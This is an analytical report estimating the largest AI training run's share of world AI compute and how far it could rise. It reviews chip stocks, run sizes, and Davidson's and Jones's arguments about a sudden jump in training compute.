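# The largest AI training run's share of world compute, and how fast it could rise

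## Training runs, chips and the question of a sudden jump

A training run is the long computation by which a developer such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI turns data into an AI model. It uses many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so people who forecast AI progress closely follow the size of the world's largest run. That run takes up about one per cent or less of what the world's AI chips could compute in the same months. The other chips are used to answer users' questions, run experiments, choose advertisements and perform many other tasks. If a developer or a government moved a large part of them into one run, the largest run could grow many times over without any new chips.

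### The stages of a training run

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, and training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers pass enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm corrects the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

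Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Software can often score mathematics and computer code, so a developer can repeat the cycle many times without human judges.

Pretraining uses data that already exists, while reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to generate its own attempts. Generating them is inference, which means running a model to produce output, and a chip does less arithmetic per second during inference than during training.

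Here the size of a run includes both stages unless a source counts differently, as some do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends in AI, has a database of models. *Estimation*, which documents that database, puts the computation for fine-tuning (further training of a finished base model) in a separate column.

### What the other chips do

Inference for users is the most visible other use of computing power. OpenAI serves around one billion people, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Newer "reasoning" models require more computation per question because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

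Most of the research half also goes to work other than large training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only around a tenth of that on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. The final runs' share of FLOP may be higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after a failed job.

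Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. Outside estimates suggest that recommender systems, which pick posts and advertisements for each user, used roughly half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Google assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, which rents chips to other firms and runs Google's models for corporate customers. Smaller language-model companies use some of the rest, as does work on image and video generation, biology and robotics.

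Reallocation means moving existing chips out of any of these uses and into one training run.

### Units of measurement

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The notation 3e27 means a 3 followed by 27 zeros.

AI chips differ in speed, so their total computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100e by dividing its rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Two chips with the same rated speed can still perform quite differently in practice.

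An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's rated speed. Training in 8-bit arithmetic can therefore get up to twice as many operations from the same hardware, though each is less precise. The calculations below use 1e15 FLOP per second throughout.

The stock of AI compute is all the AI chips installed and working at a given date, measured in H100e. Sales data overstate it somewhat, because delivered chips may wait months to be installed in a data centre. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. It put the operating stock at that date at about 16 million if installation lags delivery by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two quarters. The uncertainty range of the sales estimates typically spans a factor of two. The estimates also include retired chips, but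 these are few compared with recent purchases.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves in practice. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why it falls well short of 100 per cent: processors wait for data from memory, chips wait for data from one another across the network, and some of the work does not divide evenly among them. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume only 5 to 20 per cent in their article and 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix, so this figure is uncertain.

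### The size of a run

Four quantities fix the size of a run:

FLOP of a run = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Take one million H100e, a speed of 1e15 FLOP per second each, a utilisation of 35 per cent and a duration of 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Then

1,000,000 × 1e15 × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3e27 FLOP.

As a reference conversion, **one million H100e running for 100 days produce about 3e27 FLOP**. The total is proportional to both the number of chips and the duration, so 100,000 H100e produce 3e26 in the same time and ten million produce 3e28. Utilisation is the weakest assumption. If a run consisted mostly of reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation, the same million H100e would produce a little under 9e26.

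The identity can also be used to estimate a run's length from its compute and chip count. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each worth about 0.32 H100e, for a total of about 7,900 H100e. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the run at around 2e25 FLOP. At 35 per cent utilisation, that would take about 84 days, which is plausible. This doesn't independently confirm the compute estimate, though, because that estimate is itself based on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration.

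A second method counts the operations that the model requires, so it doesn't need a utilisation figure. Each weight in the network takes about two FLOP when a text fragment passes forward through it and about four more when the correction passes back. For a language model, total FLOP is therefore about 6 × the number of weights × the number of text fragments in the training data. Epoch AI prefers this method when a developer has published these details. Developers of the largest models seldom do, so outsiders have to estimate from the number of chips and the days they ran.

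### Stock, share and duration

The share is the largest run's FLOP divided by the FLOP that the whole stock could perform in the same period. With the same 35 per cent utilisation on both sides, the identity becomes

largest run = stock × share × duration × 3.5e14 FLOP per second,

where the last number is what one H100e delivers in practice. Three things can make the largest run grow: a larger stock, a larger share or a longer duration. Their growth factors multiply. Faster chips need no term of their own, because H100e already counts them in the stock, and a run with better than 35 per cent utilisation shows up as a slightly larger share.

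Past growth in training compute has come mostly from using more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the compute used to train leading models grew 4.8-fold a year, or 3.2-fold with duration held fixed, so longer runs contributed a factor of about 1.5 a year. Another Epoch AI analysis, of leading models since 2018, attributes annual factors of 1.69 to the number of chips, 1.53 to duration and 1.41 to the speed of each chip. Utilisation improved by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, based on only 22 models.

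The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. That is close to the 3.2-fold growth at fixed duration, which suggests that the share has hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match and the 90 per cent interval around 3.2 runs from 2.3 to 4.3. The second analysis implies growth of about 2.4-fold in chips and speed together, close to the 2.5-fold that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found for the largest single installations. At that rate the share would have fallen. Neither comparison suggests that a rising share drove recent growth.

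Longer training runs cannot keep contributing to compute growth at this rate for long. At 1.5-fold a year, run length would rise from 100 days to a full year in a little over three years. The largest run's share of world compute can rise much further. Headroom is the factor by which that run could grow on existing chips. At a share of one per cent, it is at most 100, and lower if some chips cannot be redirected.

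### How a smooth trend can hide a leap

Suppose the stock doubles every year, chip prices hold steady and each year's largest run lasts 100 days. These numbers are invented.

| Year | Chips bought (million H100e) | Stock (million H100e) | Share | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 1% | 3e26 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1% | 6e26 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 1% | 1.2e27 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 10% | 2.4e28 |

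Chip purchases and spending both double every year, so someone with perfect data on them would notice nothing unusual in year 4. Yet the largest run, which had also been doubling every year, grows twentyfold that year. The old trend would have taken about 4.3 years to produce that increase, so it amounts to 4.3 trend-years.

Other users need not lose any chips. The stock outside the largest run still grows, from 39.6 million H100e in year 3 to 72 million in year 4, though more slowly than those users had expected. While the total stock is expanding this fast, a developer can do much of a reallocation by assigning new chips to the run and leaving the old ones where they are.

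### Why it matters whether progress is smooth

Many forecasts of gradual AI progress start from the observation that compute and investment rise gradually. There are good reasons to expect this. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of their returns will expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the results before committing more. Lead times slow them further. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five.

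These constraints all limit the stock of chips. The same article points out that its argument applies less directly to the size of training runs, which could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger fraction of their chips. In that scenario the rising share only prolongs an existing trend, but the share could arithmetically rise faster.

Even if AI capabilities rise continuously with compute, they will jump suddenly if compute does. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, by Tom Davidson, uses a framework in which capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Forecasters often combine these two inputs into effective compute, which is training FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

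According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a faster transition leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger, less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and less time for the technology to spread beyond whoever has it first. A one-time jump in the largest run could bring about part of such a transition even if the trends in chips and spending did not change.

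Whether it could happen on a scale that matters depends on several premises:

- The largest run's share is small enough to leave substantial headroom.
- A single developer or a government can get control of enough of the other chips.
- What the larger run yields is worth the revenue and research it displaces.
- Chips of different types in different places can work together on one run.
- Reallocation is much quicker than waiting for ordinary growth.
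- The additional compute buys a large gain in capability.

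## How large the share is now

The largest training run can jump in size suddenly only if it uses a small share of the world's stock of chips. There are three reasonable ways to calculate that share, with different numerators or denominators, and they can give quite different results for the same run.

### Three measures

The share is a run's FLOP divided by the FLOP the whole stock could perform in the same period. At the reference utilisation of 35 per cent, 16 million H100e can perform about 4.8e28 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 5e26 FLOP over those 100 days has a share of about 1 per cent.

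The annual share is the same run's compute divided by the compute the stock performs in a year. Sixteen million H100e perform about 1.8e29 FLOP in a year, so the run's share is 0.28 per cent. This measure can be calculated without the run's duration, which developers seldom publish. But it is a poor guide to how much larger a run could be, because a developer that used every chip in the world for 100 days would still have an annual share of only 27 per cent.

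The chip share is the number of chips in the run divided by the number installed worldwide, both measured in H100e. Amazon's Indiana campus, for example, had about 700,000 of the company's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to only about 470,000 H100e. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of chips at a site from satellite images and building permits, without knowing anything about the run.

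If a run keeps its chips busy and reaches 35 per cent utilisation, its chip share equals its share of FLOP. Reinforcement learning at lower utilisation makes the chip share larger. Suppose that half of the 5e26 FLOP came from reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilisation. The run would then need about 370,000 H100e for 100 days instead of 165,000, and its chip share would be 2.3 per cent, although its share of FLOP would still be 1 per cent. A developer using the same method could enlarge this run by a factor of about 43, rather than 97, before running out of chips. For a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, the chip share therefore gives the better estimate of headroom.

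### The world's stock

There is no official register of AI chips, so Epoch AI adds up sales of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using financial reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia accounted for more than 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

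At the end of 2025, 16 million of the 20 million were working if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. This suggests a short lag after delivery, but Epoch AI points out that chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company takes delivery, for example when they sell to a firm that assembles servers. In its model of OpenAI's chips, Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of one quarter. Sixteen million is therefore a sensible central figure, and 12 million is near the low end.

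The stock has grown since then. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the computing power that vendors add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Vendors had sold a total of 16 million H100e by September 2025 and 20 million by December, so they sold roughly 4 million in the last quarter. If quarterly sales kept growing at the same rate, the total sold would have reached about 25 million by the end of March 2026, 31 million by the end of June and 39 million by the end of September. About 39 million H100e would then be working at the end of 2026 if the lag between sale and use is one quarter, or 31 million if it is two.

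Two other figures help to check this extrapolation. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million working at the end of 2025 would grow to about 42 million a year later. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI count from July 2026 of more than 60 very large data centres, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100e. This is well above the 31 million that the extrapolation gives for chips sold by then, most likely because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

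A reasonable estimate of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 is about 40 million H100e, with a plausible range of 30 to 50 million. Direct observation cannot narrow that range much yet, because the 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* in September 2026 held only an estimated 44 per cent of the total.

### The largest runs

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5e26 FLOP. The figure fits what outsiders know of xAI's hardware. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, the company's data centre in Memphis, had reached 200,000 H100e by February 2025. At 35 per cent utilisation, that many chips would perform 5e26 FLOP in about 83 days. xAI may have used only some of them, or used them for longer.

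Developers have since released many stronger models, but they usually keep the training compute secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic partly disclosed its own on 4 December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute its Claude models need, and that most of those released in 2026 had used less than 1e26 FLOP, some much less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A run of 1e26 FLOP would occupy only about 33,000 H100e for 100 days.

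McCandlish was referring to most of the Claude models released during the year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", but did not name any of them. *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The word "most" allows for exceptions, presumably the largest models, and the statement does not cover unreleased models.

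McCandlish was also arguing about regulation. He said a threshold of 1e26 FLOP would miss some capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 1e25 for large developers. That gives the company a reason to stress how little compute its models need. But he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, and he acknowledged that publishing the figure hurts Anthropic competitively. His statement is probably accurate, but it is weaker evidence about other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

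The most likely exceptions are Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. Before the announcement, outside guesses for Mythos reached 1e27 FLOP or slightly more. One can derive such a number from a site's electrical power. A 300-megawatt site can run about 200,000 H100s, which would perform about 1.3e27 FLOP in three months of 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from hardware and prices, revised his own figures in backslashN's thread after the statement. He had guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 models, a tier below Mythos, with 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 25,000 H100s and 16-bit arithmetic are more likely, which cuts the FLOP to a quarter, about 7.5e25, but only halves the number of chips. For Fable 5.0, he assumes 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

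Nesov also guesses that the next step up, a pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. His earlier estimate for a leading model of 2027 was 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit, which is again four times as many FLOP and twice as many chips.

### The share of each run

Grok 4's training run comes to about 1 per cent of the 16 million H100e working at the end of 2025, and that of a Claude model trained with 1e26 FLOP comes to about 0.2 per cent. This understates Grok 4's share, because xAI trained it when there were far fewer chips. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so it was about 5.3 million H100e in January and, assuming steady growth, about 7.7 million at the end of April, when the run was probably under way. Grok 4's share of the April stock is about 2 per cent.

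The table gives these sums and the equivalent ones for later runs, assuming that every run lasts 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation. The stock figures assume a one-quarter installation lag, and those after 2025 come from the extrapolation above.

| Run | FLOP | Date of stock | Working stock (million H100e) | Share | Annual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | End of 2025 | 16 | 1.0% | 0.28% |
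| Grok 4 | 5e26 | April 2025 | 7.7 | 2.1% | 0.59% |
| Claude model at 1e26 | 1e26 | End of 2025 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| Claude model at 1e26 | 1e26 | June 2026 | 25 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Fable 5.0 (Nesov's figure) | 3e26 | End of 2025 | 16 | 0.6% | 0.17% |
| Anthropic's next run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5e27 | End of 2026 | 40 | 1.2% | 0.34% |

Grok 4's chip share would be 2.6 per cent if xAI used all 200,000 H100e at Colossus 1. This is higher than the 2.1 per cent in the table only because that many chips would have finished the run in 83 days instead of 100.

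The date chosen for the chip stock affects the share more than any other choice in the table. Dividing a run from early 2025 by the chip stock of late 2026 gives 0.4 per cent, about a fifth of the share when xAI trained the model.

### The main errors

Undisclosed runs are the most serious problem, and they can only raise the share. Grok 4 is the largest run with a public estimate, but an undisclosed run may be larger. OpenAI and Google have published no comparable totals for their recent models, and Anthropic's chart of pretraining results includes models it has not released.

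The size of data centres sets a rough limit on the share. At the end of 2025, a 100-day run using all 470,000 H100e at the Indiana campus would have performed about 1.4e27 FLOP, or 3 per cent of world compute. A run spread over several sites could have been larger. OpenAI's entire fleet, then about 1.7 million H100e, would have reached about 11 per cent, but OpenAI needed many of those chips to serve users.

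Site figures for 2026 are less certain. Epoch AI named xAI's Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November, and had reported in May that xAI aimed to expand it to about 1.4 million H100e, which would be 3.5 per cent of a stock of 40 million. A single run is unlikely to have used the whole site, since xAI agreed to rent part of it to Anthropic.

The number format can change the result by a factor of two. The reference conversion uses the H100's 16-bit speed, which is about half its 8-bit speed of 1.979e15 FLOP per second. If a run's FLOP are 8-bit operations, the denominator should count 8-bit operations too, which halves the share. A run of 1.3e27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, the old guess for Mythos, has a share of about 1.3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, compared with 2.7 per cent under the 16-bit conversion. If Grok 4's total is made up of 8-bit operations, its share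 in April 2025 falls to about 1 per cent.

As Nvidia's new Rubin chips spread, the reference conversion will overstate how much 16-bit arithmetic the stock can do, and so understate the share of 16-bit runs. By Nesov's figures, 8-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit on Rubin chips, compared with about twice as fast on the H100. Rubin capacity that counts as one H100e by its 8-bit speed therefore does less than half of an H100's work in 16-bit.

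It is also hard to decide where a run begins and ends. Some published totals cover only pretraining, but reinforcement learning can improve a model a good deal without changing its pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's data. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. A count that leaves out the later training would therefore be misleading, although these scores don't measure how much compute that training took.

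Nesov infers from the loss figures that both OpenAI and Anthropic probably continue pretraining older models instead of starting from scratch each time, and he suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, one could count the extra training as a separate, fairly small run or add it to the original run for a larger total. He also thinks that Anthropic may have trained one of its Opus models partly on the output of the larger Mythos. Such a model's own training could use less than 1e26 FLOP even though it depended on a run that used more.

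The installation lag matters less. If 12 million H100e were working at the end of 2025 instead of 16 million, the share of world compute used by a 5e26 FLOP run would rise from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent. If all 20 million were working, it would fall to 0.8 per cent. The lag has more effect on runs from early 2025, because the stock was growing fast. Grok 4's share that April would be 2.9 per cent with a two-quarter lag and 1.7 per cent with none.

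### A range for the share and the headroom

At the end of 2026 the whole stock could perform about 1.2e29 FLOP in 100 days. If Grok 4 were still the largest training run, its share would be 0.4 per cent, or about 0.3 per cent with a stock of 50 million H100e. This is close to a lower limit, because it assumes no growth in the largest run for about a year and a half, while the stock grew fivefold. A run that filled the largest data centre would take 3 to 4 per cent, but there is no public evidence of a run that large.

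The central estimate is about 1 per cent, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. One per cent of the late-2026 stock would be a run of 1.2e27 FLOP, a little more than twice Grok 4's compute and slightly below Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model. Grok 4's share was about twice that when xAI trained it. Anthropic's statement is a reason to lean towards the lower part of the range, though OpenAI, Google or xAI could have done a much larger run than Anthropic without outsiders knowing.

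The headroom is then a factor of about 100, with a range of roughly 30 to 300. These factors hold only if a developer could put every working AI chip in the world into one 100-day run and use them as efficiently as a normal run does. Measured from Grok 4 alone, the headroom at the end of 2026 would be a factor of about 240. Chips installed since that run account for a factor of five, and the remaining factor of nearly 50 already existed when xAI trained the model.

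## The argument that the share could jump, and how its forecast has fared

The largest training run could grow about a hundredfold if someone chose to devote enough existing chips to it, and since 2018 several writers have argued that someone might. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest version of this argument in section 4 of his *Takeoff speeds report*, published in early 2023.

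### How the argument runs

The small share makes a jump possible, but someone must also have a reason to raise it. Davidson thinks that AI well short of human level could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. If it could do a fifth of all cognitive work, for example, people could concentrate on the other four fifths, with 25 per cent more workers on each task. On a naive calculation, world output would then rise by about a quarter, or $20 trillion. When Davidson wrote, AI chip sales came to about $20 billion a year. He concluded that governments, armed forces and technology companies were greatly underestimating AI, and would raise their spending as fast as they could once they realised this. He calls this moment "wake up". He expects it by the time AI produces such sums, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations.

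More spending cannot quickly produce more chips. Davidson used three figures to estimate how fast production could expand. Revenue at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had been growing by about 15 to 34 per cent a year. In the Second World War, most of the countries he looked at expanded munitions production by about 22 to 57 per cent a year. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build. He guessed that the world's supply of chips would grow by about 25 per cent a year after wake up, and he would be surprised if it grew by more than about 50 per cent.

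Raising the share only requires people to assign chips differently, so it could happen faster than raising chip production. In Davidson's forecast, the largest run grows quickly at first, mainly because its share rises. Once the share reaches its ceiling, the run's compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

The argument depends on one developer being able to get the chips and make them work together. Davidson expected the engineering to be much harder than in the past, and he did not know how long it would take. The argument also depends on the larger run producing a much more capable model, which could happen if moving from AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive work to AI that can automate all of it takes only a modest amount of additional compute.

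In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson puts the chance of going from one to the other in under a year at about 25 per cent, assuming that AI reaches human level this century. A rising share is central to those fast cases. But he also points out that much recent progress came from a rising share, which cannot keep rising indefinitely. If the share is already near its ceiling when AI becomes that capable, progress could slow.

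The share can jump only if the motive to raise it appears suddenly. If companies discover AI's value gradually, they can raise the share gradually too, and the largest run will grow faster than before without a jump. Davidson's forecast has a single "wake up" moment, which makes a jump more likely than if companies and governments woke up to AI's value years apart.

### Davidson's ceiling and pace

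To estimate how much the largest run could grow, Davidson needed a figure for the world's total computing power. Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute in Washington, spent about ten hours estimating annual chip production, and Davidson assumed that the stock in use was twice that. Discrete GPUs are graphics processors separate from a computer's main chip, and they include both AI chips and gaming cards. By this estimate, the world's discrete GPUs could perform about 2e28 FLOP running at full speed for a year. Adding the graphics processors built into laptops and similar devices brings the total to 4e28, and adding ordinary processors, such as those in phones, brings it to 2e29. Davidson warned that any of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

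He then guessed that a single run could realistically use at most 10 per cent of the year's total. A developer could reach that annual share by using 30 per cent of the world's chips for four months, which he thought already somewhat aggressive.

Ten per cent of the world's capacity came to between 2e27 and 2e28 FLOP, depending on which chips he counted. The largest publicly known training run in July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 2e24 FLOP. A run using ten per cent of the world's capacity could therefore have been 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, or three to four orders of magnitude.

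Davidson expected most of this room to disappear by 2030 even without a jump. He guessed that the largest run's cost would rise about 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's supply of chips grew only about fivefold. The run's share would then rise 80-fold, leaving room for a further increase of one to two orders of magnitude.

He gives two different figures for how fast the share could rise after wake up, and does not explain the difference. In the detailed discussion he guesses a tenfold rise every two years, which he converts to a growth rate of about 110 per cent. In the summary, and when he adds up the growth of the whole run, he uses 75 per cent. Both rates are continuously compounded, so the share would grow by a factor of 3.0 a year at 110 per cent and 2.1 at 75 per cent. A hundredfold rise would take a little over four years at the higher rate and about six at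 the lower one.

Either rate would look more like a steep trend than a jump. But Davidson also thought it conceivable that the share could rise a hundredfold in one year with enough effort, or only tenfold in four. He called his central guess a "wild guess" and based it on little more than the pace of the previous decade and an allowance for harder engineering.

In the fastest case, one large buyer could make a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's chip output and use it for a training run 100 times larger than any before. Davidson says developers could prevent this by scaling up early, which would leave no room for a jump later.

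### Two earlier versions

OpenAI made part of the argument in 2018 in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis better known as "AI and Compute". It reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and predicted that this growth could continue for several more years. Companies still used most of their neural network compute for inference, so they could repurpose or buy much larger fleets of chips for training. The largest runs used hardware that had cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

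Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) made the bolder forecast that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had just released, would set off projects 100 times larger within months. By an overhang, Jones meant a period in which people could already build a far more powerful system but have not realised it. GPT-3 cost about $5 million in computing to train. Jones estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so any of them could afford a run 100 times larger. The chips existed too. GPT-3 had needed about 500 GPU-years, and 500 of the Nvidia chips he assumed would have made up about 1 per cent of the company's data-centre sales in one quarter.

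He listed several things that might prevent it. Connecting 500,000 chips is a very different problem from connecting 500, and he thought engineers could probably design around it, though perhaps not within months. Several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could also exhaust Nvidia's supply.

The forecast failed. Nine months after posting *Are we in an AI overhang*, Jones wrote in its comments that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance of a run ten times GPT-3's size within 18 months of the post, but he now thought a run 100 times its size was very unlikely. He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 about as strongly as he did, and had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade whoever controlled the budgets.

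A hundred times GPT-3's compute is about 3e25 FLOP. GPT-4 fell a little short, at about 2e25. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, used about 5e25. So the hundredfold increase took more than three years. Jones was right that the money and chips were available, but that alone did not produce a jump. Davidson's separate premise about "wake up" covers the step that Jones got wrong.

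### The share from 2012 to 2021

The share has risen very fast before. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, a network that recognises images, on two gaming cards in less than a week. According to OpenAI, most large results before 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and those from the next two years used 10 to 100. Beyond that, adding chips brought little benefit until researchers found better ways to divide the work. A later project that searched automatically for good network designs ran on 800 GPUs for four weeks.

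Davidson estimated how much of this growth came from a rising share. A 300,000-fold increase over six years is a continuous growth rate of 210 per cent a year. He subtracted 30 percentage points for cheaper computation and another 30 for growth in the number of chips. The remaining 150 per cent means the share rose about 4.5-fold a year, or roughly 8,000-fold over the six years. Both deductions are assumptions, and he left himself a note to redo the calculation with better data. Even if the world's stock of compute had grown at twice the rate he assumed, the share would have risen more than a hundredfold.

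The share could grow this much because it began so close to zero. Two gaming cards were a negligible part of the world's supply, and a university laboratory could use ten times as many chips with little effect on the supply for everyone else. A developer that already uses one per cent of all AI chips can increase its share tenfold only twice before it is using all of them.

The rise stopped at about the time OpenAI described it. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute in the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's rate of one doubling every 3.4 months would have produced about ten doublings. The stock of chips kept growing. If it grew at the rate Davidson assumed for the earlier period, it increased about sixfold in those three years, and the largest run's share fell by at least two thirds.

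### The share since 2020

The largest runs then began to grow again, by about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI. Some of that growth came from training for longer, and without it the runs would have barely outpaced the world's stock of compute. On current trends, longer training will stop helping around 2027, when the leading runs reach about nine months. Beyond that length, according to Epoch AI, a developer would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms.

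By Jones's measure, the share has risen moderately. He compared GPT-3 with the chips Nvidia sold in one quarter and got about 1 per cent. If Grok 4 used all 200,000 H100e at Colossus 1 for 83 days, it took about 45,000 chip-years. Nvidia sold AI chips equivalent to about 830,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so the same comparison gives about 5 per cent of what those chips could do in a year. A fivefold rise in about five years is far slower than the growth before 2018, and this measure also rises when runs get longer.

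GPT-4 allows a more direct check on the share. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, using about 7,900 H100e of chips. According to Epoch AI's sales data, which begin that year, Nvidia sold about 118,000 H100e of A100s in the first six months. If the stock was twice a year's production, as Davidson assumed, Nvidia's AI chips then totalled about 470,000 H100e, and GPT-4 used 1.7 per cent of them. Counting Google's own chips would lower that share a little. Grok 4's share in the spring of 2025 was about 2 per cent. The share barely changed in the three years between the two runs, as ChatGPT appeared and investment in AI soared.

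The largest run's share of world compute has probably fallen since then, because the stock of compute has grown about fivefold while Grok 4 remains the largest disclosed run. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI had extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That number now looks too high, because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP.

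A lack of large sites does not explain the pause. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, as fast as the world's stock of AI computing has grown since 2022. Epoch AI also reports that developers have trained single models across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. Developers put much of their extra computing into other work, including the experiments on training methods that the news site Transformer describes.

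The recent fall in the share is less certain than it appears, because the largest run may be secret. When Davidson took PaLM as the largest run in July 2022, OpenAI was already training GPT-4, which was about ten times larger, and the public did not learn of it until the following March. A secret run ten times larger than the largest known run today would use 5e27 FLOP. That would take about 1.7 million H100e running for 100 days, more than the 1.4 million xAI plans for Colossus 2, so a developer would have to combine several sites or train for longer. A run only two or three times larger than the largest known one would be much easier to hide.

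### Davidson's headroom with today's figures

Davidson's method needs only the world's capacity over a year at full speed, his ceiling of 10 per cent, and the size of the largest run. The table applies it to several dates. The rows for 2025 and 2026 use working stocks of 16 million and 40 million H100e respectively. The last row assumes that the largest run takes 1 per cent of the stock for 100 days.

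| Date and largest run | World capacity in a year (FLOP) | Ceiling for one run (FLOP) | Largest run (FLOP) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022, PaLM | 2e28 | 2e27 | 2e24 | 1,000 |
| July 2022, GPT-4 | 2e28 | 2e27 | 2e25 | 100 |
| End of 2025, Grok 4 | 5e29 | 5e28 | 5e26 | 100 |
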